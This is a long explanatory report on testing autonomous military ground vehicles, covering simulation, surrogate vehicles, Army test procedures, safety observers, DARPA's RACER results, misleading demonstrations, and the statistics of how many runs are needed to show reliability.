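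Before each attack, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The review can't settle this in advance because the answer depends on who is there at the time. But the lawyers can attach conditions to their approval. If operators fail to reject most of the wrong labels, the lawyers might allow the gun to fire only at drones, or only where a patrol has confirmed that no civilians are present. The engineers then have to add those conditions to the vehicle's operating limits and work out who will check that they are met.

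## Testing from simulation to trials with soldiers

Testers check whether a vehicle's operating limits, fallback rules and firing conditions work in practice. They start in conditions where no one can be hurt and increase the danger in small steps, so that they find most faults before a loaded vehicle drives near people. The early steps are part of developmental testing, which checks whether the vehicle works as designed. Later, in operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions.

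For the resupply vehicle, the team might set these conditions for moving from one step to the next (all illustrative):

| Step | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|
| Software and sensor tests | In new recordings from wet grass, the software recognises a prone dummy from at least 10.75 metres |
| Simulation | The team can explain every simulated collision and has dealt with its cause |
| Surrogate vehicle | The software detects dummies in real grass about as well as in simulation |
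| Proving ground | Every emergency stop works, and the vehicle stops 2 metres short of dummies at the edges of its operating limits |
| Failure and adversarial tests | Every fault that testers introduce leads to the planned fallback |
| Soldier experiments | The team has found and fixed the cause of every stop that a safety observer ordered |
| Operational testing | A named official accepts the remaining risk |

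The team will usually go through the table more than once, because a software fix late in the sequence can mean starting again from the first row.

### Recordings and simulation

Engineers can test driving software before it controls a vehicle. They carry the vehicle's cameras and lidar past dummies lying in grass, record the data and play it back to the software on a test bench. This shows how far away the software first recognises each dummy, and engineers can repeat the same test after every change. But a recording can't show how the vehicle would respond to the software, because the footage keeps moving towards the dummy even if the software commands the vehicle to brake.

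In a simulation, when the software brakes, the vehicle slows and the next picture changes to match. The Department of Defense recommends running the vehicle's actual software in the simulation where practical. It also prefers government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. It holds that simulation should complement live testing but never replace it.

The main attraction of simulation is the number of runs it allows. If grass height, light, wetness, the person's posture, vehicle speed and radio delay can each take five values, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. At 15 minutes a run, a crew testing live for eight hours a day would need about 490 days to try each combination once, while a few dozen computers could simulate them all overnight.

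Testers can also have a program vary the weather, terrain and sensor noise at random, a method called automatic domain randomization. This produces odd combinations that a tester might never think of. People still choose what varies and by how much, so the runs won't include wet camouflage, for example, unless someone has added it to the simulator.

Grass is also hard to simulate, because real stalks bend, overlap and scatter laser light. The team therefore has to repeat some of the simulated trials on real ground and compare the results. Averages alone can mislead. If the simulated vehicle always stops between 2.5 and 2.7 metres from the dummy and the real one stops between 1.4 and 3.8, both could average 2.6 metres, but the real vehicle would sometimes break the 2-metre rule. The Department of Defense so wants testers to compare the spread of the results as well.

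### Finding the edge of safe performance

Testers learn very little from many simulated runs, because the vehicle either stops easily or has no chance of stopping. They learn more from runs where a small change in conditions turns a success into a failure. The Department of Defense describes tools that search for conditions where the results change rapidly, so that testers can concentrate on them.

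Suppose a first round of simulation gives these distances at which the software recognises a prone dummy in wet grass (illustrative):

| Grass height | Midday | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 18 m | 15 m |
| 15 cm | 17 m | 13 m |
| 20 cm | 16 m | 9 m |
| 25 cm | 14 m | 5 m |
| 30 cm | 7 m | 4 m |

At full speed on wet grass, the software needs at least 10.75 metres. At midday it has that distance in grass up to 25 centimetres high, but with a low sun it falls short at 20 centimetres, a height the operating limits allow. A search program could next try 17.5 centimetres and keep halving the gap between the tallest grass that passed and the shortest that failed. Three more rounds would locate the height at which the software starts to fall short to within half a centimetre. The program has to repeat each height many times because the software may recognise a dummy on one run and miss it on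 the next.

The grass height at which the system actually starts to fail may differ by several centimetres from the simulated one. But testers can use the search results to focus their limited outdoor time on wet grass between 15 and 20 centimetres high, late in the day. Tests run only at midday would have missed the problem. If the live results are similar, the team has to improve the software or lower the limit on grass height when the sun is low.

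### Surrogate vehicles

A surrogate is a stand-in vehicle that runs the real driving software before the intended vehicle is ready. In an example from the Department of Defense, aircraft software moves from a simulated model to a cheap small drone, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the intended aircraft. The battalion's team could bolt its sensors and computer to a light commercial buggy.

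The buggy exposes the software to real dust, vibration and mud on the lenses, and it costs less to wreck than a prototype. It can't show how a loaded tracked vehicle brakes on clay or how close it comes to tipping over. Even the detection results carry over imperfectly, because if the buggy's lidar sits half a metre lower, for instance, more grass will block its view.

This step is particularly useful for software that began in the car industry. In the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026), Ethan Stump, a scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, says much commercial software relies on assumptions that don't always hold for the Army, such as the presence of roads.

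### The Army's procedure for remotely driven vehicles

Once the team has a complete vehicle, it can use the U.S. Army's test procedure *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), usually cited as TOP 02-2-541. The Army's test centre at Aberdeen, Maryland, wrote it for vehicles that a person drives remotely.

The procedure begins with protecting the testers. Any vehicle that could injure or kill someone needs an independent emergency shutdown system, which testers must check before they do anything else. They also set distances that people and equipment must keep from the vehicle, based on where it could go if it moved without a command or accelerated at full throttle. Early control checks take place with the wheels or tracks off the ground. The main tests that follow include these:

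| Test | What testers do | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spots | Map what each camera shows, then combine the views | Could a crouching person fit where no camera looks? |
| Status reports | Compare the operator's screen with independent measurements | Does the screen show correctly when people can approach? |
| Emergency shutdown | Restrain the vehicle, start a slow, wide turn and trigger each shutdown system | Does each system make the vehicle safe to approach? |
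| Fine control | Drive two laps of a figure eight at about a tenth of top speed | Can the operator keep within a lane at most 1.5 times the vehicle's width? |
| Corners | Turn into two narrow roads from left and right, by day and by night | Can the operator check the side road before turning? |

The corner test uses two roads, one about 75 percent wider than the vehicle and the other about 50 percent wider. If the resupply vehicle is 1.5 metres wide, it has less than 40 centimetres on each side on the narrower road. The two roads, two directions and two light conditions make eight combinations, and testers try each at least three times, for a minimum of 24 turns. Twenty-four turns are enough to reveal a camera that points the wrong way, but far too few to measure how often a competent operator clips a wall.

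Testers also record what the operator can tell from the screen when the vehicle is on slopes, in water or on soft soil. A remote operator cannot feel the tracks begin to slip, as a driver in the cab would, and may know only that the picture has stopped moving.

For the radio test, held indoors, testers connect the operator's controls to the vehicle by cable and weaken the signal in equal steps until the link fails. They then watch the vehicle for three minutes, or for 20 percent longer than its programmed delay if that is more, in case it does something undocumented. The resupply vehicle waits one minute before reversing towards its last point of contact, so testers would see it start to move within the three minutes. Next, they strengthen the signal in steps half as large and record what happens when the link returns. At this stage they would see the effect of any old "resume" order still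 stored in the radio.

The procedure sets few pass/fail criteria. Testers mostly describe how well the vehicle and its controls worked, and others decide whether that is good enough. In 2010 the U.S. Army was still developing a method to measure how closely a fast vehicle follows its remote driver's steering.

A larger gap is that the procedure does not cover vehicles that drive themselves, and the Army does not appear to have published an equivalent for them since. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, fill part of the gap. Both set out methods and duties, but neither has a standard course like the figure eight. The battalion's team can use the 2010 tests for the two ends of the route, where a soldier drives. It has to design its own tests for the 5 kilometres in between, starting with ones that use dummies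 in the grass.

### Recording what the software detected and chose

After a vehicle nearly hits a test dummy, testers can ask a remote driver what was on the screen, but with self-driving software they need a log of what the sensors measured, what the terrain map contained and which action the software selected. The Department of Defense calls this logging cognitive instrumentation.

Suppose the resupply vehicle stops 25 centimetres from a dummy. Bystanders see a near miss but can't tell what went wrong. The log shows that the lidar detected the dummy at 14 metres, but the map recorded it as grass. At 12 metres the recognition network rated the shape 40 percent likely to be a person, but the software was set to brake at 50 percent. The rating passed 50 percent at 9 metres, and the brakes then worked perfectly, stopping the vehicle in 8.75 metres.

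The engineers now know that the sensor and brakes are sound. If they lower the setting to 40 percent, the vehicle will stop 3.25 metres short in the same situation. It may also brake for more tufts of grass, so testers have to repeat the test for needless stops. If the log had shown no lidar return, the engineers would have looked at the lidar's mounting or range. If it had shown a person on the map and the vehicle had kept going, they would have looked for a coding error.

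This log doesn't show why the network arrived at 40 percent. The Department of Defense warns that testers may need further tools to interpret learned software and may be overwhelmed by the volume of data. The recording equipment can also distort the test. The U.S. Army cautions in its 2010 procedure that heavy instruments can affect how a vehicle performs and that wireless ones may interfere with its radio.

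### Making things go wrong

A vehicle that passes tests under normal conditions must also cope with faults. In failure path testing, engineers deliberately trigger sequences of events that could lead to an accident. The Department of Defense suggests testing with invalid inputs, slow or broken networks and overloaded computers, among other faults. Testers can introduce many of these faults with software that alters sensor readings or overrides driving commands.

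Covering a camera on the resupply vehicle creates a fault that is easy to detect, because the picture goes dark. Testers should also freeze the lidar on its last reading, which may look normal. They could shift the reported position by 50 metres, either suddenly or a metre at a time, to find out which shift the vehicle detects, and they could shut down the main computer on a slope. In each case they check whether the vehicle goes into the planned fallback and whether the operator's screen shows what has happened.

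Adversarial testing adds an opponent who looks for weaknesses. A team playing the enemy might jam the radio just as the vehicle enters a narrow stretch, or leave a bundle of clothes on the track to make it stop where a drone is waiting. The Department of Defense points out that assumptions about the enemy's behaviour may not match real threats. A test team also knows things about the vehicle that an enemy would have to learn, but it may miss a trick that an enemy finds by accident.

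Testers cannot try every combination of faults, because ten single faults already make 45 pairs. Some pairs are much worse than either fault alone. For example, if the lidar freezes while the radio is down, the vehicle has no current view of the track and no operator to help it. Testers therefore have to use the hazard log to choose the pairs likely to be dangerous, and automate tests of the rest in simulation.

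A runtime monitor makes these tests safer because it can brake when the driving software fails, but it can also make it harder to see how often the software fails. If the monitor prevents ten collisions in a day, testers should record ten driving software failures as well as ten monitor successes.

### Accidents during tests

Public reports of accidents in UGV tests are scarce, so engineers outside a programme can learn little from its mistakes. The armed robot SWORDS is a partial exception. Its maker blamed the robot's uncommanded movements on a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that overheated after testers left the robot on a steep slope for hours.

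A ten-minute slope test would have missed that last fault. Supply vehicles often wait on slopes for hours, so testers should leave the resupply vehicle on a slope for just as long, fully loaded. A loose wire may appear only after many kilometres of vibration, which is a reason to repeat the emergency-stop tests late in the programme as well as at the start.

Smaller mishaps are worth recording too. In an example of test results, the U.S. Army describes a vehicle that drove slowly into a V-shaped ditch, struck the far side with its nose and suffered minor damage there before climbing out. A tester who noted only whether it got across would have recorded a success. The procedure calls for a list of anomalies throughout the tests, including uncommanded movement, wrong status reports, abrupt behaviour and crossings of safety boundaries. Testers must also note whether each one left the vehicle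 unsafe to approach.

### Fort Hood and the safety observer

Soldiers use vehicles in ways that engineers don't expect, so testers bring soldiers in before the design is final. Before these trials begin, the Army needs a safety release, which lists the remaining hazards. The Department of Defense describes such experiments as a process of discovery, separate from certification. An experiment that reveals many new problems may therefore be more useful than one that goes smoothly.

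One of the largest trials with soldiers took place at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 2022, after three years of workshops and live and virtual experiments. Soldiers drove prototypes of the Robotic Combat Vehicle over terrain like that expected in battle. The trials also tested how well the vehicles identified and avoided obstacles, and whether they could fire on the move. The Army considered the trials a success. But a safety observer followed every vehicle in case of an incident, according to Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles*.

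Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, the project manager, said safety was an often overlooked obstacle to autonomous vehicles. "We need to move away from that," he said of the observers, especially if the Army wanted to field "provably safe" systems. An observer is a sensible precaution with unproven software, but in combat, sending a crewed vehicle behind each UGV would expose the people the UGV was supposed to keep out of danger.

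Observers also make the results harder to interpret. If an observer stops a vehicle 3 metres from a tree, testers don't learn whether it would have stopped by itself a metre later. They can get a partial answer by replaying the log in a simulation from the moment of the stop. At a minimum, they have to count the stop as an intervention, whatever the replay shows.

An observer may not protect people very well. If the observer follows the resupply vehicle at 30 metres and takes a second to react, the vehicle, at full speed on wet grass, travels another 11.25 metres before it halts. To stop it in time, the observer would have to spot a man lying in the grass from more than 41 metres away, with the vehicle blocking part of the view. A second observer ahead of the vehicle and off the track would be more useful for that hazard.

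A team can withdraw observers gradually as the evidence improves. The observers might first follow the vehicle, then watch from fixed posts along the track, and finally monitor it from a control room with a stop button. The Army planned three more years of soldier sessions with the prototypes after Fort Hood, but halted the programme in 2025.

### RACER's speeds and missing intervention counts

The best public figures on fast off-road driving come from RACER, a DARPA programme that began in 2021. DARPA gave the competing teams identical vehicles, sensors and computers, so differences in their results came mainly from software.

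Army Technology reported on the first RACER experiment, in the California desert. DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) describes a later experiment at Fort Irwin, which was the first with nobody aboard the vehicles. A safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) gives the results from Texas.

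| Experiment | Runs | Distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, March 2022 | More than 40 | About 3 km each | 32 km/h |
| California, March 2023 | More than 55 | 396 km in total | About 40 km/h |
| Texas, late 2023 | More than 30 | More than 240 km in total | 48 km/h |

In California in 2023, the vehicles spent 24.6 hours on their courses, averaging 16 kilometres an hour. That is less than half the highest speed, and the average is the more useful figure for a supply run.

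The Texas experiment was the most demanding of the three. The teams had never worked in the area or seen sensor data from it, and they got no practice before the official runs. The courses included trees, ditches and creek crossings. DARPA reported equivalent results at night. Results from unfamiliar terrain are much stronger evidence than a fast run on a familiar course, because software trained in only one place is likely to do badly in another.

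None of these accounts gives the number of interventions. Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said the teams had increased their speed while reducing interaction with the vehicles, and DARPA set stricter targets for the second phase. But the distances could mean very different things depending on the number of interventions. Ten in 396 kilometres would average one every 40 kilometres, or one every eight trips along the battalion's 5-kilometre track, while a hundred would average one every 4 kilometres, or more than one per trip.

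Byron Boots, whose team had come first in the early rounds, said in 2023 that RACER had produced a prototype at level 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Those levels mean roughly that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment but not yet in real operations.

In October 2025 engineers at Fort Hood used a 12-ton tracked RACER vehicle in a breaching demonstration, shown in DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). The following month, soldiers playing the enemy used smaller RACER vehicles for reconnaissance in a live exercise at Fort Irwin, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. Such an exercise is a harder test than a planned course because neither side knows exactly what the other will do. In *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, Daigle (2026) reports DARPA's statement that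 vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in late 2025. She doesn't say how many runs that covers or whether other runs needed help.

On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets together at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the Army's account, calls this the first complete test of the system, from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground. The operator sent the vehicles to an area, and one went ahead while the other three waited. When the lead vehicle detected a possible target, it stopped and waited for orders. The run ended with a simulated rocket hitting a target about 275 metres away.

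In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, Jason Gregory, a DARPA adviser, said that movement, detection and tracking were autonomous but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The operator received each detection as a cropped picture, which may leave out people standing next to the target.

About two dozen military and government visitors watched the test. Testers said afterwards that the vehicles were ready to be deployed on other missions, including supply, but one successful run isn't enough evidence for that. DARPA planned another test with soldiers for December. That test will be more informative if DARPA publishes how often the soldiers had to take over.

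### Why demonstrations mislead

A demonstration shows that a vehicle can perform a task at least once, but buyers usually need to know how often it fails. Organisers have good reasons to avoid testing for failures in front of visitors.

The organisers of a demonstration choose its route. A company that drives a 1-kilometre loop 20 times can truthfully claim 20 kilometres of autonomous driving, though its software has dealt with only 1 kilometre of different ground. Participants may also rehearse. Soldiers told Janes that they began practising on 1 October for the Fort Hood breaching demonstration at the end of that month. Rehearsal is proper preparation for a dangerous task with explosives, but it removes many of the surprises that a test should include.

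During a test, the operator may be one of the engineers who built the vehicle. An engineer who knows that it struggles with wet ditches will slow it down before each one without mentioning it. An ordinary soldier won't know to do this, so the vehicle may perform worse on the same route when a soldier operates it.

Small corrections are the easiest interventions to leave out of a count. A vendor may count an emergency stop but not a nudge to the steering or a new waypoint that leads the vehicle round a bush. Before the first run, testers should define an intervention as any occasion when a person takes over or corrects the vehicle, and then have someone independent count them. They should also report every run that started, including those that ended early.

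The American company Forterra built a breaching vehicle from a Ford pickup truck. In August 2026, the vehicle drove itself through an area at Fort Bragg while its automated turret destroyed attacking drones, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). The article does not give the number of runs, interventions or missed drones, so a safety engineer could not use the demonstration to estimate any of the rates in a hazard log.

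Competitions are fairer in one respect, since several vehicles attempt the same task. Diehl Defence won the Mule trial, a transport event, for the second year running at the European Land Robot Trial in June 2026, according to Shephard Media's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026). The win shows that the German company's vehicle did better than its rivals that week, but judging whether it is good enough for a battalion would require the scores and the number of interventions.

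Harper reported in August that service members would operate vehicles in "realistic field conditions" at the Pentagon's GroundBreaker 1 event at Camp Grafton, North Dakota, and comment on how usable and effective they were. Companies that did well might then be invited to bid for prototype contracts. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results from the October event.

### Operational testing

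Operational testing should remove most of these advantages. Ordinary soldiers drive and supervise the vehicle, the testers choose the conditions, and the developer's engineers stay away from the controls. For the resupply vehicle, an infantry company might run deliveries every day for two weeks, with its own crew maintaining the vehicle and other troops playing the enemy.

Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers must also evaluate AI software with data that the developer has never had. This independent set may not share any examples with the data used for training or earlier tests. It has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and false inputs, and grow over time. The rule prevents a developer from tuning the software to the test data. However, two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart count as different examples even though they are almost identical. The battalion's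 testers should therefore make their recordings on different days and different tracks from the developer's.

The Department of Defense requires testers to examine the soldiers and the software together. Testers measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds, and they record unexpected outcomes. They also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected performance, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react.

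Testers could check whether an operator can predict the vehicle's behaviour by pausing the operator's screen 50 times during the trial and asking what the vehicle will do next. Suppose the operator is right 48 times but wrong both times the link has failed, expecting the vehicle to stay put when it reverses. A score of 96 percent would obscure these two errors, which matter most because the vehicle could hit a soldier standing behind it. Even though the vehicle followed its design, the operator's training or the vehicle's response to a lost link would still need to change.

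The manual has a gap for self-driving vehicles. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "person" or "grass". It doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a score. The manual would normally cover a network that recognises people, but a team that also trains a steering program by trial and error has to find its own method for that program.

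The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. Whether it is still in force is unconfirmed, so a programme should check the official directives website before relying on it.

Even a well-run operational test leaves out part of the danger. The troops playing the enemy can fly drones over the track, but soldiers who know the drones carry no explosives may not dive into the grass as they would at the front. So testers still have to place the dummies in the grass and start the drone attack just as the vehicle approaches.

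## How much test evidence is enough, and what a software change undoes

Suppose the resupply vehicle makes four deliveries a day during the infantry company's two-week trial and completes all 56 without a failure. A vehicle that fails one delivery in 20 would still do this about 6 percent of the time. Whether 56 deliveries are enough depends on how often the battalion can tolerate a failure and how sure it needs to be. As before, all figures for the vehicle are illustrative.

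### The zero-failure rule

If each run succeeds with probability R, and no run's result affects another's, the chance that n runs all succeed is Rⁿ. Testers look for the lowest R that could plausibly have produced a clean record. They often treat a chance of 5 percent or less as implausible, which gives

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R

For a reliability of 95 percent, the formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 clean runs. If they plan for it in advance, they can allow one failure in exchange for a longer test:

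| Reliability to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Testers call this 95 percent confidence. It means that a vehicle below the required reliability would pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95 percent chance of meeting the requirement.

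Under the rule, a vehicle that fails half as often as the requirement allows has only about a 22 percent chance of completing all 59 runs without a failure. A developer therefore needs either a vehicle much better than the requirement or a longer test that permits some failures. Testers have to choose the test length and the number of failures allowed before the first run. If they plan for 59 runs without a failure, but respond to one failure by extending the test to 93 runs and allowing no more, a vehicle that is only 95 percent reliable passes about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5.

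The same arithmetic applies to detecting the soldier in the grass. The software would have to recognise 299 prone dummies in time, without a miss, to support the assumed miss rate of 1 in 100, and about 1.5 million to support the miss rate of 1 in 500,000 that would make the accident "improbable".

### Counting by distance

Some failures, such as leaving the track or hitting a person, can happen at any point on a trip, so testers count them by distance. If serious events occur at a steady rate of r per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is e^(−rd), which falls to 5 percent when rd is about 3. After d kilometres without a serious event, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/d per kilometre. For 3,000 kilometres, that limit is about one event per 1,000 kilometres.

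The resupply vehicle would cover 3,000 kilometres in 600 trips along its 5-kilometre track. Over a service life of 1,000 trips it would cover 5,000 kilometres, so even 600 trips without a serious event are compatible with five such events in service.

One event during the test weakens the result. If events occur at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of at most one in d kilometres is e^(−rd)(1 + rd), which falls to 5 percent when rd is about 4.74. The 3,000 kilometres then show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is no higher than one event per 630 kilometres, or about eight in the vehicle's life. Engineers will want to strike the event from the record once they fix the fault, but a strict count then starts again from zero, because the event-free kilometres were driven with the old software and nobody has yet tested the fix.

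### Forty-five combinations

Suppose the team wants to test five surfaces (dry earth, wet earth, gravel, wet grass and a ford), three levels of visibility (midday, low sun and light mist) and three link states (good, delayed and lost). Testing each of the 45 combinations 59 times would take 2,655 runs, or 83 eight-hour days at 15 minutes a run. Showing 99 percent reliability in each combination would take 13,455 runs and about 420 days.

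Very few vehicles would pass. A vehicle that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 in every combination would have a 93 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,655 runs. A vehicle that is only 95 percent reliable in each combination would pass in about two of the 45 by luck.

Forty-five runs can also cover only a tiny share of the conditions a vehicle might meet. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly troops and enemy action could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. It warns that repeating a test under identical conditions shows how much results vary but reveals little about performance in other conditions. A test plan therefore needs enough different conditions as well as enough runs.

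### Fewer runs, more assumptions

In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations so that each run provides information about several conditions at once. Fifteen of the 45 combinations are enough to cover every pairing of surface and visibility level, surface and link state, and visibility level and link state. At 59 runs each, that takes 885 runs instead of 2,655. The saving is justified only if no failure needs three particular conditions together. A delayed link might be harmless on wet grass at midday, and low sun might be harmless with a good link, but a delayed link, wet grass and low sun together could cause both the software and the operator to stop the vehicle too late.

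Sequential testing lets the team stop as soon as the results are clear. Suppose the team wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a vehicle that is 95 percent reliable, and at most a 10 percent chance of rejecting one that is 99 percent reliable. Under a standard sequential rule, the vehicle passes after 71 runs without a failure. Each failure adds 40 runs to that requirement, and two failures in the first 25 runs lead to rejection. A fixed-length test with the same error limits takes 153 runs, while the sequential test averages roughly 100 for the better vehicle and fewer for the worse one. These figures hold only if the chance of failure stays the same throughout, so engineers can't adjust the software between runs.

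Testers can also count earlier results towards the total by using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior knowledge with new data. If the team starts with no opinion about the vehicle's reliability and gives full weight to 40 earlier successes on the surrogate buggy, it needs only 18 more successful runs to be 95 percent sure of 95 percent reliability. If it counts each earlier run as half a run, it needs 38. The team has to judge how much weight to give the earlier runs from how closely the buggy resembles the tracked vehicle, and it can't use the calculation to check that judgement. Testers should write the weight down before they see the new results.

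Simulation offers the largest saving. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of cheap simulated runs and small numbers of realistic ones. The large batches show which borderline conditions are worth testing in the field. If the field results disagree with the simulation, the team corrects the simulator and repeats the affected batches. This approach assumes that the simulated vehicle fails under the same conditions as the real one.

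### When runs are not independent

The zero-failure rule applies only when runs are independent. Ten runs past the same dummy on one afternoon share the same light, grass and posture, so the later runs add little evidence. If the team does 60 runs over six such afternoons, and results within an afternoon have a correlation of 0.5, a common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 11 independent runs, which, without a failure, support a reliability of only 76 percent.

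Adding vehicles doesn't solve the problem if they all run the same software, because they share its faults. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different situations the vehicles encounter. If ten vehicles each drive 300 kilometres on the same track in the same week, the total of 3,000 kilometres overstates the evidence considerably.

A shared fault can also disable a whole fleet at once. For example, a counter that stores milliseconds in 32 bits runs out after 49.7 days. If the driving software mishandles this, 20 vehicles switched on the same morning will all fail within minutes of one another. Testers who restart the vehicle every day would never see the fault, however many kilometres they drove.

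Independence matters most when designers rely on a backup. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the driving software when a validated runtime monitor can step in. Suppose 299 clean trials show that the software misses at most 1 prone dummy in 100, and another 299 show the same for a monitor with its own sensor. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same dummy at most about once in 10,000 trials. Showing that rate directly would take almost 30,000 clean trials instead of 598. But if wet camouflage defeats both sensors, the combined rate could be close to 1 in 100, so the team has to test the two together in the conditions most likely to defeat both.

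### What an average hides

Suppose the resupply vehicle always fails to recognise a prone soldier in wet grass under a low sun, and meets that situation on 1 trip in 200. If it works perfectly otherwise, its average reliability is 99.5 percent. If testers choose 299 trips that match the mix of conditions in service, they still have a 22 percent chance of never meeting the situation. Over 1,000 trips in service, the vehicle would meet it about five times.

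An average also counts a late delivery and a dead soldier as equal failures. The battalion can set a different requirement for each type of failure. It might accept 29 clean runs as evidence of punctual delivery, but require 59 for the lost-link response and 299 with prone dummies in the worst approved grass and light. Most of the testing would then address failures that could kill people. The report to the approving official should give each result separately and mark untested conditions as untested, so that good results elsewhere don't obscure the gaps.

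### What happened to the argument about self-driving cars

The best-known version of these calculations is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report on how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

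That was the easiest case. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over around 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Google's test cars had then driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before sale. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

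The debate has since shifted from test miles before release to the records of cars in service. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises studies of the robotaxi company Waymo. Over 7.1 million miles, its cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury per mile than human drivers. A later study of 56.7 million miles separated crashes into eleven groups of types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar difference in insurance records, with bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles 92 percent lower than for the overall driving population.

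Quartz (2026) reported that by March 2026 the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles, with 94 percent fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injury than human drivers. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20 percent difference in the RAND example, and counting serious injuries together with deaths provides more events to compare. Settling the question for deaths alone would take 275 million miles without a death. At its recent pace, the fleet probably passed that distance later in 2026, but this would be enough only if it did so without a death.

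Results from a single city may cover too few miles to assess the most serious crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have about a 30 percent chance of having none, so even a record of zero would be weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles have fewer such crashes. Waymo shows separate city results only where it has enough miles for a comparison, and armies could do the same for terrain and weather.

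An army can't get the rest of this evidence from Waymo, whose cars travel on city roads that the company has already mapped. Their 220 million miles equal about 71 million trips along the battalion's track. The battalion also has no benchmark unless somebody has counted how many soldiers are injured by crewed trucks per kilometre driven on similar tracks.

Ukrainian units reported 31,398 ground-vehicle missions for October 2026, which would total about 630,000 kilometres at an assumed 20 kilometres each. But most of the vehicles were driven remotely, and the count excludes failed trips. If units also recorded aborted trips, interventions and injuries, they could produce more evidence in a month than most test programmes gather in years.

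### Checking a simulator against field runs

To validate a simulator, testers first choose the measurements that matter, such as the distance at which the software recognises a dummy. They fix the simulator's settings and record its predictions before they go into the field. Then they run the real vehicle in the same conditions and subtract each prediction from the measured result to get a residual.

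The team has already simulated recognition distances in wet grass. Suppose it now compares four of them with average field results:

| Grass and light | Simulated | Field | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, midday | 18 m | 17.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 20 cm, midday | 16 m | 15 m | −1 m |
| 10 cm, low sun | 15 m | 13 m | −2 m |
| 20 cm, low sun | 9 m | 6 m | −3 m |

The simulator overestimates the distance by about 1.6 metres on average, but by much more under a low sun, so subtracting 1.6 metres from every prediction would be a mistake. In 15-centimetre grass under a low sun, it predicted 13 metres, above the required 10.75. If the error there is midway between the errors at 10 and 20 centimetres, the true distance is 10.5 metres and the software fails. The team has to correct how the simulator handles glare, or lower the grass limit further than the simulation alone suggested.

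Engineers can always adjust a simulator until it matches the field runs they already have, so they need to hold some runs back and check the adjusted simulator against those. The Department of Defense also suggests analysing field and simulated results together to find where they diverge.

It also points out that some driving software works properly only in real time, so a simulation that runs faster may lose realism. Such a simulation might never reproduce a fault that occurs when a message arrives a tenth of a second late. The team can run most trips fast and repeat a sample in real time to see whether the results change.

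Even when field results match a simulator's predictions, there may be too few trials to confirm its estimates for rare events. Suppose the simulator predicts a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and 59 field trials produce no misses. The trials are consistent with that prediction, but they rule out only rates above about 1 in 20. Any claim that the rate is lower than that depends on the simulator being accurate.

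### Reading a growth curve

During development, engineers expect failures and want to know whether the software is improving. A performance growth curve plots failures, such as interventions, against distance driven. A common form is

N = k × d^b

where N is the total number of interventions after d kilometres, and k and b are numbers that engineers fit to the data. If b is less than 1, interventions are becoming rarer. If the resupply vehicle's results fit k = 2 and b = 0.5, the curve gives:

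| Distance driven | Total interventions | Average so far | Current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 20 | 1 per 5 km | 1 per 10 km |
| 400 km | 40 | 1 per 10 km | 1 per 20 km |
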